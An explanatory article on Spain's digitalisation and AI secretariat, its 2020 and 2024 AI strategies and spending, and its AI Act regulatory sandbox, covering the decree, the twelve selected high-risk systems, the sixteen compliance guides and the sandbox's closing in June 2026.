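# Spain's Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and AI and its AI Act sandbox

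## The department and its national AI strategy, from 2020

The Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial, SEDIA) is the Spanish government department that leads national policy on artificial intelligence. It draws up the national AI strategy, runs grant programmes for companies and universities, and prepares Spain's rules for applying the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. It is headed by a Secretary of State, who ranks directly below a minister.

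Outside Spain the department is known mainly for its regulatory sandbox, in which organisations worked through the AI Act's requirements on their own systems with guidance from officials. Spain presented the plan with the European Commission in June 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, chose twelve participants in April 2025 and closed the scheme in June 2026. It also founded a specialised supervisory agency, AESIA, before the Act became law. In a 2025 press release, *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo*, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública called its own sandbox a European pioneer and cited the EU's Digital Decade report in support.

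### Origin, structure and leadership

SEDIA dates from January 2020, when Royal Decree 2/2020 of 12 January created a Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation with three secretariats of state, according to the ministry's structure decree in BOE (2020), the official gazette. (A royal decree is a government regulation that ranks below an act of parliament.) The other two secretariats covered the economy and telecommunications. The same reorganisation abolished the older Secretariat of State for Digital Advancement, and SEDIA and the telecommunications secretariat divided its functions. SEDIA took the grant files that were still active, but the telecommunications secretariat took the early stages of those same files. Tribunal de Cuentas' *Informe de fiscalización del Programa 467G* (2024), a report by Spain's court of audit, traced errors in the records of old grants to this split.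 Since the end of 2023, SEDIA has belonged to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service.

A decree of March 2021 (BOE, 2021) gave SEDIA a Directorate-General for Digitalisation and AI and allowed the government to recruit its head from the private sector. *Real Decreto 1185/2024, de 28 de noviembre* (BOE, 2024) later set out three directorates-general for SEDIA: one for digital services and audiovisual media, one for data and one for AI. Cybersecurity moved from SEDIA to the telecommunications secretariat, and SEDIA took over audiovisual regulation from that secretariat.

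The Directorate-General for AI carries out the national strategy, drafts AI rules and coordinates their application. It also funds research, promotes the use of AI in business and runs programmes for AI in Spanish and the country's other languages. The department both pays Spanish firms to adopt AI and writes the rules for it, and a single sub-directorate is responsible for promotion and regulation. AESIA and Red.es are also attached to the ministry through SEDIA. Red.es is a public company, chaired by the Secretary of State, that manages many of the grants.

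Carme Artigas, a data entrepreneur, was the first Secretary of State, from January 2020 until the end of 2023. In her last months in office, Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU and led the member states' side in the final negotiations on the AI Act. Mayte Ledo succeeded her, and María González Veracruz took over in 2024. González Veracruz moved from the post of Secretary of State for Telecommunications, to which the government had appointed her in October 2022 (ESMARTCITY, 2022).

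### The 2020 strategy

Prime minister Pedro Sánchez presented the National AI Strategy (Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, ENIA) on 2 December 2020. He promised €600 million of public investment for 2021 to 2023, according to La Moncloa's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), a government news release. SEDIA wrote the strategy with a working group of other ministries and had the task of coordinating it. The text, Gobierno de España's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020), sets out 30 measures under six axes:

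1. scientific research and innovation in AI;
2. digital skills, and keeping or attracting talent;
3. data platforms and infrastructure, including supercomputing and language technology;
4. the use of AI in business;
5. the use of AI in public administration;
6. an ethical and legal framework to protect individual and collective rights.

Much of what followed began with the strategy's sixth axis. The government reasoned that AI created legal and ethical uncertainty as well as opportunity, and that Spain had to find out whether its existing law was sufficient. The axis included five measures: a national quality seal for AI, observatories to assess the social impact of algorithms, a Charter of Digital Rights, a governance model for AI ethics built around an advisory council of experts, and forums for public debate. None of these is a sandbox or a supervisory agency, but the axis does list principles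 that later became legal duties under the AI Act, including human oversight, data governance and traceability (the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a decision).

The Spanish government committed to AI sandboxes in *Componente 16 Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, the AI chapter of its recovery plan for spending Spain's share of the EU's pandemic recovery money. It undertook to pass the legislation needed for these sandboxes, where participants and the regulator would test new applications against the existing rules, and expected small and medium-sized firms to gain most. It also promised that the quality seal would be compatible with the coming European law.

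Component 16 had a budget of €500 million, all from the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility and equal to 0.7% of the recovery plan. The government allocated €299.6 million to 2021, €113.8 million to 2022 and €86.6 million to 2023. It assumed that each public euro would attract three from private investors, and it aimed to raise the share of Spanish companies using AI from under 15% to 25% by 2025. Other parts of the recovery plan were to fund the ENIA measures outside the component, including those of the education and universities ministries and most of the fifth axis.

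### The 2024 strategy

On 14 May 2024 the government approved a successor, the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024. The stated reason was how fast the technology had changed since 2020. The new strategy has three axes instead of six. Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the bill to apply the AI Act in Spain, describes them in its explanatory memorandum as strengthening the basic means of developing AI, spreading its use in the public and private sectors, and developing AI that is transparent, responsible and humanistic.

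The priorities moved towards computing power and language models. The government planned €90 million of improvements to MareNostrum 5, the supercomputer in Barcelona, according to the slides in Gobierno de España's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024). It also backed ALIA, a family of language models in Spanish and the co-official languages such as Catalan and Basque. The ethical commitment remained as the third axis, and AESIA now had a fundamental role in promoting ethical AI and seeking social consensus on it, according to the Spanish press release, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024).

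The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function's *The Government approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) gives €1,500 million for 2024 and 2025, on top of €600 million "already mobilized". The announced €1,500 million averages €750 million a year, compared with €200 million a year under the first strategy. Most of it was again to come from European funds.

### What was awarded and spent

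These are all announced sums, and there is less information about what happened to them afterwards. The most detailed official account of the first strategy is Gobierno de España's *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), a progress report from May 2023. It lists each initiative's budget and whether the award procedure was complete. The table below totals those entries by axis. "Awarded" means that the government had chosen the recipients or signed the grant, which happens before the money is paid out.

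| Axis | Budget (€ million) | Awarded by May 2023 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research | 152.0 | 50.0 |
| 2. Skills and talent | 65.4 | 1.4 |
| 3. Data and infrastructure | 88.6 | 35.8 |
| 4. Business | 233.7 | 105.0 |
| 5. Public administration | 100.0 | under way, no figure |
| 6. Ethical and legal framework | 4.3 | 0 |
| Total | 644.0 | 192.2 |

About 30% of the budget had reached the award stage when seven months of the three-year strategy remained. Component 16 alone had €413.4 million scheduled for 2021 and 2022. The comparison suggests a late start, but it is rough because the table includes money from other parts of the recovery plan and has no award figure for public administration.

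Two large calls account for most of the money the government had awarded. One gave €105 million to 217 business projects, 69% of them from small and medium-sized firms. The other gave €50 million to five research consortia with 78 members, working on farming, energy and medicine. The recovery plan had planned about €100 million for this second call. The government later added five regional projects with similar aims, worth €68.5 million, whose programme was still in process in May 2023.

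The sixth axis had €4.3 million, less than 1% of the budget, for the quality seal and the sandbox together. By May 2023 the government had awarded a contract for the sandbox but had not yet approved the decree to start it. It had already delivered two other promises under this axis at little cost: the advisory council in July 2020 and the Charter of Digital Rights, a declaration without legal force, in 2021.

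In September 2024, Spain's court of audit, the Tribunal de Cuentas, reported on programme 467G, a line in the ordinary state budget for research and development in digital technology, covering 2015 to 2022. SEDIA and its predecessors had €776.4 million in initial budget credits over those years and used €161.9 million, or 21%. Loans to companies were the main cause of the underspending. The budget set aside the same €67.6 million for them every year, but the department lent nothing in 2019 and 2020. According to the court, SEDIA did not sufficiently explain why it kept budgeting money it was unlikely to use.

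SEDIA is not responsible for all of that figure, because it existed for only three of the eight years and spent the first on a budget that parliament had passed in 2018 for its predecessor. Still, the numbers did not improve under SEDIA. Competitive grants and loans under the programme fell from €19.8 million in 2018 to €8.8 million in 2020 and €3.2 million in 2022, partly because Red.es took over some of the aid and new money came through the recovery plan.

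The auditors also criticised SEDIA for not tracking whether the projects it funded had produced results, whether the companies survived, or why so many had to return their grants. They also faulted it for leaving nearly all the assessment of applications to outside bodies, including a private firm that checked applicants' finances.

A joint committee of the Spanish parliament endorsed these findings in October 2025. It called on SEDIA to plan over several years with measurable goals, to rethink its dependence on outside contractors for essential public functions, and to consider replacing the main grant scheme with a more effective one (BOE, *Resolución de 7 de octubre de 2025*, 2025). Neither the audit nor the 2023 progress report gives the total that Component 16 paid out, so the €600 million and €1,500 million figures are best read as planned amounts.

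### The AI Act and the idea of a sandbox

SEDIA set out to test the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It builds on the EU's product-safety rules and applies directly in every member state, but each state must name its own supervisory authorities and set penalties.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next category, only under strict requirements. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, in areas listed in Annex III such as hiring, education, credit and border control. Others are high-risk because they are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery, or safety components of those products (Annex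 I). An Annex III system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A third group is subject to disclosure rules. Chatbot users, for instance, must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems face no specific requirements. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, under separate rules.

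Most of the work on a high-risk system falls to its provider, the organisation that develops it or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, identifying foreseeable harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and testing the measures against it. Training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must check them for bias. Technical documentation must show how the system meets the law. The system must log events automatically so that someone can later trace what happened, and it must come with instructions its users can understand. Its design must allow a person to oversee, override and stop it. It must also be suitably accurate and withstand errors and cyberattacks.

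Before the system goes on sale, it undergoes a conformity assessment to check that it meets all these requirements. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, but an approved outside body assesses some systems, including many medical devices. In each country, a notifying authority approves and oversees these bodies, while market surveillance authorities inspect the systems on sale and can impose penalties.

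The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or changes it substantially takes on the provider's duties. Importers, distributors and product manufacturers also have obligations.

This is a long list for a small company, and much of it depends on judgment, such as what counts as "sufficiently" representative. A regulatory sandbox is meant to help with such questions. The idea comes from finance, where the British regulator opened an early and influential scheme in 2016. In a sandbox under the AI Act, a company and a public authority agree on a plan for developing or testing a system for a limited time, usually before it reaches the market. The authority gives guidance on what the law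 requires.

A company in the sandbox remains liable for any damage it causes to others and must still comply with data protection law. The authority can halt the testing if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. The main protection for participants is that a company faces no administrative fine for infringing the Act during the sandbox if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. At the end, the company receives a report on what it did and learned. Inspectors and assessment bodies must take that report into account in the company's favour, which may shorten the conformity assessment, but the company still has to pass it.

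## Designing the sandbox, 2022 to 2024

### The announcement and its timetable

Spain and the European Commission presented the sandbox in Brussels in late June 2022. They wanted regulators and AI companies to work out together how to meet the Act's requirements, and to turn that experience into guidelines for smaller firms, according to the European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022).

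Spain agreed to run and finance the pilot. The budget was about €4.3 million over roughly three years, from the EU recovery money that funded the national AI strategy. The Commission committed to less, offering an existing expert group as the channel for cooperation with other member states, which could follow the pilot or join it. Spain would share the guidelines with all member states, along with methods that national supervisors could use to enforce the Act.

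The tests were to begin in October 2022 and produce results in the second half of 2023, during Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU. Spain missed both dates. The sandbox's legal basis, a start-up law that lets the government create temporary sandboxes for new technology, dates only from December 2022. The ministry consulted on a draft decree in spring 2023. In October 2023 it invited interested companies and experts to pre-register, without promising them any preference, as esmartcity.es reported. The cabinet approved the final text, Royal Decree 817/2023, in November, but the sandbox still had no participants when Spain's presidency ended. SEDIA issued the call for applicants on 20 December 2024, 26 months after the tests were due to start.

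Ordinary procedure explains part of the delay. BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) lists reports on the draft from the ministries of industry, interior and justice, the data protection authority (AEPD) and the competition authority. Spain also held a general election in July 2023. The caretaker government that approved the decree could go beyond routine business only in urgent cases or for reasons of general interest.

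The 13 months between the decree and the call are harder to explain, because the government brought the decree into force the day after publication so that the sandbox could start quickly. SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), a set of slides about the call, gives no reason for the delay. The negotiations in Brussels may have contributed. The decree used the Council's November 2022 position as its reference text, and SEDIA would have had to update its guidance whenever negotiators changed something important. By December 2024 the Act was in force, and SEDIA could use the Act's final wording to define the eligible systems.

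### Who could take part

Participants in Spain's sandbox volunteered to meet requirements that would come from the EU but did not yet bind anyone. Unlike most regulatory sandboxes, the sandbox neither relaxed a rule nor helped a government to write one, as the competition authority pointed out in its report on the draft decree, CNMC's *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023). The decree therefore has no equivalent of the protection from fines that the AI Act offers in its own sandboxes.

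Three kinds of system were eligible:

- **High-risk systems**, defined much as in the Act. A system in one of the eight listed areas of use counted only if its output mattered to a decision and could therefore create a significant risk.
- **General-purpose systems**, such as those for translation or image recognition, because other developers can build them into high-risk systems.
- **Foundation models**, which developers train on very large amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks.

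The decree excluded military and national security systems and practices that the draft Act would ban. The practices were subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, harmful social scoring, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The last exclusion had exceptions, such as searching for missing children or preventing a terrorist attack.

Companies and public bodies could apply as providers if they were resident in Spain, had a permanent establishment there, or belonged to a group represented by a member based in Spain. Their AI system could be new or already in use, but it had to be mature enough to go on the market by the end of the sandbox. A provider could propose several systems from different categories, but SEDIA would admit only one.

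Deployers, which the decree calls "users", could take part only alongside their provider. They filed their own application and named the provider in it. If SEDIA removed the provider, the deployer had to leave too.

### What participants had to do

Each participant first agreed with SEDIA on a plan setting out which requirements it would work on. The decree lists eight, which closely follow those the Act places on providers of high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. SEDIA could provide technical guides and individual advice, and was to hold monthly meetings with all participants. A group of independent experts, who were unpaid and could not enter the sandbox themselves, would also help.

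After making the changes, the provider assessed its own work, together with the deployer if there was one. It checked that the system met the agreed requirements, that its quality management followed SEDIA's specifications, that the development process and monitoring matched the documentation, and that the documentation was complete. It also had to write a report on how the changes had affected the gender gap.

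SEDIA then examined the documents. If it was satisfied, it called the provider in to present and defend the assessment. If not, the provider had three months to correct the problems, and SEDIA could ask for specific tests. If SEDIA was still not satisfied, the provider had to leave the sandbox.

The self-assessment had no legal effect outside the sandbox. It could serve as a reference for a later conformity assessment but did not replace one. The maker of a new medical device, for example, still had to pass the assessment under medical device law, although the body responsible for that assessment could observe the sandbox assessment.

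The final stage was monitoring the system in use. The provider drew up a plan, in proportion to the risk, for collecting data from deployers and other sources, and used the data to check that the system still met the requirements. If the system was already on the market, the provider could limit the monitoring to one or a few deployers. If a serious incident might break the law, participants had to report it as soon as possible, along with the steps they had taken to reduce the risk. SEDIA would forward the report to the sector's regulator if there was one.

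### Data, liability and the end of the sandbox

Participants remained fully subject to data protection law. If their system processed personal data, they had to sign a declaration of compliance, and SEDIA could ask for supporting evidence, including a risk analysis and a data protection impact assessment. The personal data had to stay in the participants' own systems.

SEDIA had to keep business plans, trade secrets and self-assessment data confidential. It could use fully anonymised information to write its guides, but it needed a participant's consent before presenting that participant's practices as an example.

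Providers and deployers were liable for damage their system caused in the sandbox if the damage resulted from a breach of the rules, fault, negligence or intent. They could withdraw for good reason, and if SEDIA did not answer the request within 15 working days, the withdrawal took effect. SEDIA could end a participant's tests early, for instance after a serious incident, a risk not foreseen in the application, or a refusal to supply information. Participants had no right to compensation in either case.

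At the end, each participant submitted a report. Those who completed every phase received a certificate and SEDIA's evaluation of their results. SEDIA had to publish conclusions, good practices and recommendations, but the decree set no deadline.

The decree was to last at most 36 months from 10 November 2023, or until the AI Act became applicable in Spain. The second date is hard to determine because the Act applies in stages, beginning with its bans in February 2025. Without an extension, the decree expired by 10 November 2026, five months after the sandbox closed. The AI governance bill of 2026 also provided for the decree's repeal.

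### The call of December 2024

The call offered places to 12 providers and was open for applications from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. Its scope was narrower than the decree's, which had also covered general-purpose systems and foundation models. The SEDIA slides list only high-risk systems, drawn from Annex III of the Act and from three product groups: machinery, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. A system not yet in use had to be at least a prototype tested in realistic conditions, and every application had to include one to five start-ups or small or medium-sized firms.

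Access was free, and participants received training, technical guides, consultancy and advice from the experts, but no money. They paid for their own work on the system. The Commission had estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system. The CNMC quoted this estimate but warned that the cost could be much higher in particular cases.

SEDIA scored applications to the sandbox out of 100. The last column of the table gives an invented example of a ten-person start-up applying together with a retailer that uses its software to rank job applications.

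| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum required | Invented applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation or technical complexity | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Social, business or public-interest impact | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Explainability and transparency of the algorithm | 5 | – | 4 |
| Alignment with the Charter of Digital Rights | 5 | – | 4 |
| Maturity of the system | 5 | – | 4 |
| Quality of the technical report | 10 | – | 7 |
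| Type of organisations (small firms, start-ups, deployers, partners) | 25 | – | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 72 |

The start-up passes, but it would have failed if it had scored 9 for innovation, despite a total of 69. Its 72 points would not guarantee a place, because SEDIA also prioritised variety among the systems. A good hiring tool could lose out to a system from an area with fewer applicants.

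The weights favoured small firms and joint applications. The type of organisation was worth 25 points. The two criteria closest to the national strategy's ethical aims, explainability and the Charter of Digital Rights, were worth a combined 10.

SEDIA planned for the sandbox to last 12 to 13 months, in five phases: training, a review of each system with a plan to adapt it, adaptation, self-assessment, and monitoring in use. The self-assessment phase included a simulated conformity assessment with AESIA or another body, which the decree had not required.

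### Comments on the draft

The CNMC supported the project in general but worried it would give participants an unfair advantage. They would have better-prepared products when the Act took effect, they might learn things their competitors could not, and they might steer the guides in their own favour. The CNMC wanted enough places for nearly everyone who applied, full and timely publication of the lessons, and guides written only by public authorities.

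The final arrangements fell short on all three points. The sandbox had 12 places, SEDIA could decide when to publish its guides, and the decree let third parties prepare them.

The CNMC also feared that the sandbox would stop abruptly, because the draft decree was to lapse after 36 months or when the EU regulation entered into force. It recommended adding a way for projects to continue under the new law. The government did not add one, but it changed the end point to the date when the Act became *applicable*. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so under the earlier wording the decree would have lapsed four months before the call.

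The consumer federation CECU (2023) commented on an earlier version from May 2023. It complained that the consultation period was too short. The ministry had cited urgency, although it had announced the project almost a year before. CECU's main objection was that Spain would be testing the Council's version of the Act, which protected fundamental rights less than the version then before the European Parliament. It said Spain might even test systems that the final Act would ban, such as police software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime or detects a suspect's emotions.

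The government kept both uses on the decree's high-risk list despite this objection. The delay largely resolved the issue anyway, because the Act's bans were settled by the time SEDIA took applications.

CECU also asked for an assessment of each system's impact on fundamental rights, and for people affected by a decision to have a right to an explanation and to challenge it, but the decree includes neither. The government also left the liability rule unchanged. CECU had argued that AI systems are too complex and opaque for an injured person to prove fault, so participants should either have to prove they were not at fault or be liable regardless of fault. This argument seems strong, since even the participants were still learning how to document their systems.

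The outcome of the more specific objections was mixed:

| Objection | Raised by | Result in the final decree |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a foundation model | CNMC | Met: definition added |
| Exclusion of systems for scientific research | CNMC | Met: exclusion removed |
| Preference for public bodies in the selection | CNMC | Met: preference removed |
| Residence requirement, and limit of one system per provider | CNMC | Not met |
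| Vague selection criteria without weights | CNMC | Left to the call, which set points |
| Risk of competitors sharing sensitive information at meetings | CNMC | Partly met: general confidentiality rules only |
| Insurance missing from the high-risk list | CECU | Met: life and health insurance added |
| Unclear whether public bodies could be providers | CECU | Met: definition includes them |
| Exemption for small firms that build credit-scoring systems for their own use | CECU | Not met |
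| No guaranteed role for civil society or affected groups | CECU | Not met |

The AEPD's influence is harder to trace, because the decree's preamble records that the agency reported on the draft but not what it advised. The July draft had five annexes and the final decree has seven. Both additions concern data protection. One is the declaration of compliance, and the other is the list of documents that SEDIA could request, which links to the AEPD's checklist. The agency may well have asked for both additions.

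In spring 2023, AI safety researchers suggested that Spain use the sandbox to try out measures that went beyond the Act. They proposed independent audits of companies' procedures and a shared database of incidents. They wanted the national cybersecurity institute and AESIA to organise red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. For the most advanced models, they proposed that developers notify the authorities of any system that used more than a set amount of computing power, and that the state learn to evaluate such systems for dangerous capabilities.

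Spain adopted none of these in full. The simulated conformity assessment came closest to an outside audit, but providers still did the main check themselves. Participants had to report serious incidents to SEDIA, but there was no shared database from which other developers could learn. Neither the decree nor the slides on the call provide for red teaming. Providers had to describe the computing resources behind their systems, but no threshold of computing power triggered closer scrutiny. The call also excluded foundation models, where the researchers saw the greatest risks.

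## Testing twelve high-risk systems, 2025 and 2026

### The selection

SEDIA closed the call on 30 January 2025, a week later than planned, because a technical fault had stopped companies from applying for several days. On 3 April, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced a provisional list of 12 systems from 44 applications in the press release *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025). The ministry's final decision, *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), confirmed the list later that month. It covers 41 applications, 12 accepted and 29 refused. The file numbers run up to 44, so three applicants probably dropped out before the scoring.

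SEDIA selected the two best systems in each sector, provided they reached the minimum scores. Only one machinery system qualified, and SEDIA gave the twelfth place to the best system for in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood).

| Provider | What the system does | Sector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedomena | Rates people's creditworthiness from their bank transactions | Essential services | 77.00 |
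| A Galician IT research foundation | Processes transcripts from Galicia's 112 emergency centre | Essential services | 65.45 |
| Veridas | Checks customers' ages at vending machines | Biometrics | 78.85 |
| Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds | Biometrics | 72.13 |
| Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs | Employment | 77.08 |
| Shakers | Matches freelancers with company projects | Employment | 53.98 |
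| Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents in transport infrastructure | Critical infrastructure | 81.50 |
| Loradix | Protects data traffic in the remote management of electricity distribution | Critical infrastructure | 71.08 |
| Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions about operating instructions | Machinery | 63.33 |
| Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated phone calls | Medical devices | 69.60 |
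| Bit&Brain | Helps treat and prevent sleep problems, using wearable sensors | Medical devices | 68.20 |
| Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of diseases such as diabetes | In vitro diagnostics | 60.45 |

Medical products accounted for 14 of the 41 applications. Because applicants were ranked within their sector, the Galician health service's tool for searching patient records was rejected with a score of 67.47, while Shakers was accepted with 53.98. Seven other applicants also met the minimum scores but ranked too low in their sector. SEDIA refused a second Herta system because each provider could enter only one. Eleven applications fell short of a minimum score.

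The remaining nine had not shown that their systems were high-risk. These companies had volunteered for a scheme for high-risk AI, so either their paperwork was poor or they found the Act's categories hard to apply. All five applications from education, migration and justice failed, so the sandbox had no systems from these three sensitive areas on the Act's list.

The Airbus assistant runs on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The call had excluded such models as standalone entries, but Gemini entered the sandbox as a component of the assistant.

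### Training, adaptation and checking

The ministry divides the sandbox into three phases: training and advice, analysis and adaptation of each system, and compliance with the Act. AESIA's *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025), one of the guides that came out of the project, divides it into five, as SEDIA's original plan did.

Providers were to have about six months to adapt their systems, working on their own premises with their own equipment, according to the sandbox page of Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. The sandbox ran from April 2025 to June 2026, slightly longer than planned.

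The participants did the engineering themselves. SEDIA's Directorate-General for AI ran the programme with help from outside consultants. On 10 June 2025, two months after the start, SEDIA appointed 40 independent experts. One of them was Óscar Lage, head of cybersecurity strategy at the research centre Tecnalia. His job was to review the technical guides and help answer participants' questions, according to Tecnalia's *Our colleague, Óscar Lage will participate in Spain's first AI Sandbox* (2025). AESIA, the AEPD, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency also took part, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública.

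The tests fell into two groups, according to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). One covered governance and documentation: risk management, data traceability and human oversight. The other covered technical performance, including robustness, error rates and demographic bias. Participants also went through the planned simulated conformity assessments.

In the Veridas age check, for example, the error rate would be how often the system lets a minor buy cigarettes or turns an adult away. A test for demographic bias would compare those errors between men and women, or between people with lighter and darker skin. A robustness test might repeat the check in poor light. For traceability, Veridas would have to document where its training images came from. Human oversight would require someone who could correct a wrong refusal.

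These examples are illustrations, because Veridas' *AI Sandbox in Spain* covers only the company's selection and the benefits it expected, such as official recognition, expert training and a role in shaping European standards. Veridas entered the age check because the sandbox accepted only high-risk systems. Veridas classes all its biometric identification and authentication products as low or minimal risk, so its customers may learn little from the sandbox about the products most of them use.

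Taking part also required staff time. Nico de Luis, chief executive of Shakers, told Sifted, a news site about start-ups, that with some financial support the company could have hired another person to deal with the paperwork and the government. De Luis spoke while the AI Act was still a draft, before the work began, but the final call offered no money either.

### The 16 guides

The main public product of the sandbox is a set of 16 guides, which the digital minister, Óscar López, announced on 11 December 2025. Two are introductory. The first explains the Act's obligations, deadlines and roles, and the second gives definitions and examples. Thirteen technical guides follow:

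- **Procedures:** conformity assessment, quality management and risk management.
- **Design of the system:** human oversight, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- **Records and later use:** event logs, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and technical documentation.

The last guide explains how to use 13 checklists that help a company look for gaps in its compliance and plan improvements. According to the government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), completed checklists may also help a company show supervisors that it has taken care. Most of the material is for providers, but the guides on human oversight, logs and incidents also cover duties of deployers.

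The examples help with the problem that nine applicants could not solve. According to the second guide, a camera system is high-risk if it records when employees arrive and leave to monitor their working hours, but not if it only confirms their identity at the door. The two systems have different purposes, though their technology may be almost identical.

The guides are only partly the result of the sandbox, although the government presents them that way. SEDIA had prepared earlier versions before the project began, and participants worked with them from the start. The published versions came out six months before the sandbox closed, too early to include lessons from its final months. Their running examples of how to comply are also hypothetical: the attendance system, a tool for staff promotions, one for awarding social benefits, an insulin pump, and software that looks for false police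 reports. Readers therefore don't learn what Herta or Tucuvi had to change.

### What the risk guide tells a provider to do

AESIA's *Guía de gestión de riesgos* (2025) turns the Act's risk-management requirement, Article 9, into a series of steps:

1. Decide how much risk to health, safety and fundamental rights is acceptable, as a number on a scale.
2. Describe the setting in which people will use the system, including the rights it could affect.
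3. List the system's components, what could go wrong with each, and the harm that could follow.
4. Rate each risk's probability from 1 to 3 and its impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two. The maximum is 15.
5. Reduce any risk above the acceptable level, avoid it by dropping the activity, or transfer it, for example through insurance.
6. Record the risks that remain, and repeat the process as new information comes in.

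The guide applies these steps to software that helps an employer decide whom to promote. The provider sets a low acceptable risk score of 4 because the system affects workers' rights. One risk is that the software discriminates because a group of employees is over- or underrepresented in the training data. This scores 9, with a probability of 3 and an impact of 3. A leak of employees' personal data scores 12, with an impact of 4 and a probability of 3 because nothing restricts access to the database. After the provider introduces role-based access controls, the leak's score falls to 4, which is acceptable.

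The guide does not break down the final score, but it is consistent with a fall in probability from 3 to 1. A risk with the maximum impact of 5 scores at least 5, however unlikely it is, so a provider with a limit of 4 would have to make the harm less severe or abandon the activity.

The method's weakness is that the provider chooses all the numbers. With a limit of 12, it could have accepted the data leak without doing anything. The guide acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and asks for consistency rather than numerical precision. It recommends a very low limit for systems such as an insulin pump, where a failure could kill someone. It treats insurance mainly as a way to manage risks to the company, which makes sense because a payout to the employer does not protect an employee whose data has leaked. The method is a practical starting point for a small company with no risk process,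 but a completed spreadsheet is weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Legal standing

None of AESIA's guides is binding, and following them does not prove compliance. They are meant to help until the European harmonised standards are ready. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a system that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, which is not true of a system that follows the guides. The risk guide cites a draft European standard, prEN 18228, as a future basis for risk management.

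The Commission is also preparing its own guidelines, and the Spanish guides do not bind it. AESIA promised to revise the guides as standards and guidelines appeared and after the EU approved the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. A company that follows the guides may therefore have to change some of its procedures later.

The international law firm HSF Kramer (2026) published ten notes on the guides between February and June 2026, ending with a full compilation. The notes summarise the guides for companies but do not assess how well the guides work.

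### The closing event and the official verdict

The ministry held the closing event on 12 June 2026 and declared the sandbox a success (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). The Secretary of State, María González Veracruz, gave diplomas to the teams behind the 11 systems that had completed the programme. The announcement does not name the twelfth system or explain why it did not finish. Two months later, the ministry still described the sandbox as having 12 systems and did not mention that one had not finished (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026).

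Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation gives differing accounts of how thoroughly the systems were checked. Its Spanish announcement describes the third phase as "support" for compliance, while the English version, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), describes it as "verification". The simulated assessments were a form of checking, but the ministry warns on its sandbox page that taking part does not mean a system has passed a real conformity assessment.

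SEDIA had set itself several goals, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Goal | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Clarify the Act and test the guides | 16 guides published, after participants had used earlier versions |
| Build up AESIA's expertise | AESIA took part throughout, but the announcements contain no measure of what it learned |
| Keep compliance costs down | No cost figures in the closing announcement |
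| Assess the effect of the Act's obligations | No results for individual systems or for the group |
| Influence European standards | Stated as an aim, with no example of a change |

The guides are an achievement. AESIA, an organiser of the scheme, reports that they helped participants prepare for the Act and improve their internal quality and safety procedures, but the closing announcement cites no independent evaluation. Nor does it give the number of systems that passed the simulated assessment, the changes providers made, or error rates before and after.

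The cost figures would have been especially useful, since the Commission's estimate for an average system was open to doubt and SEDIA had a dozen companies that could have recorded their actual hours and expenses. Confidentiality does not fully explain the missing information, because the decree allowed SEDIA to use anonymised information. It could have published an average cost, or a list of the most common failures, without identifying any company.

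SEDIA had also promised a final report, separate from the technical guides. At the closing event, AESIA said its next steps included publishing good-practice guides. In August 2026 the ministry still cited the 16 guides as the way it had shared the sandbox's results. On this evidence, the sandbox succeeded as a training programme and a way to improve official guidance. It is not known whether it made the systems safer or compliance cheaper.

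### Was it Europe's first?

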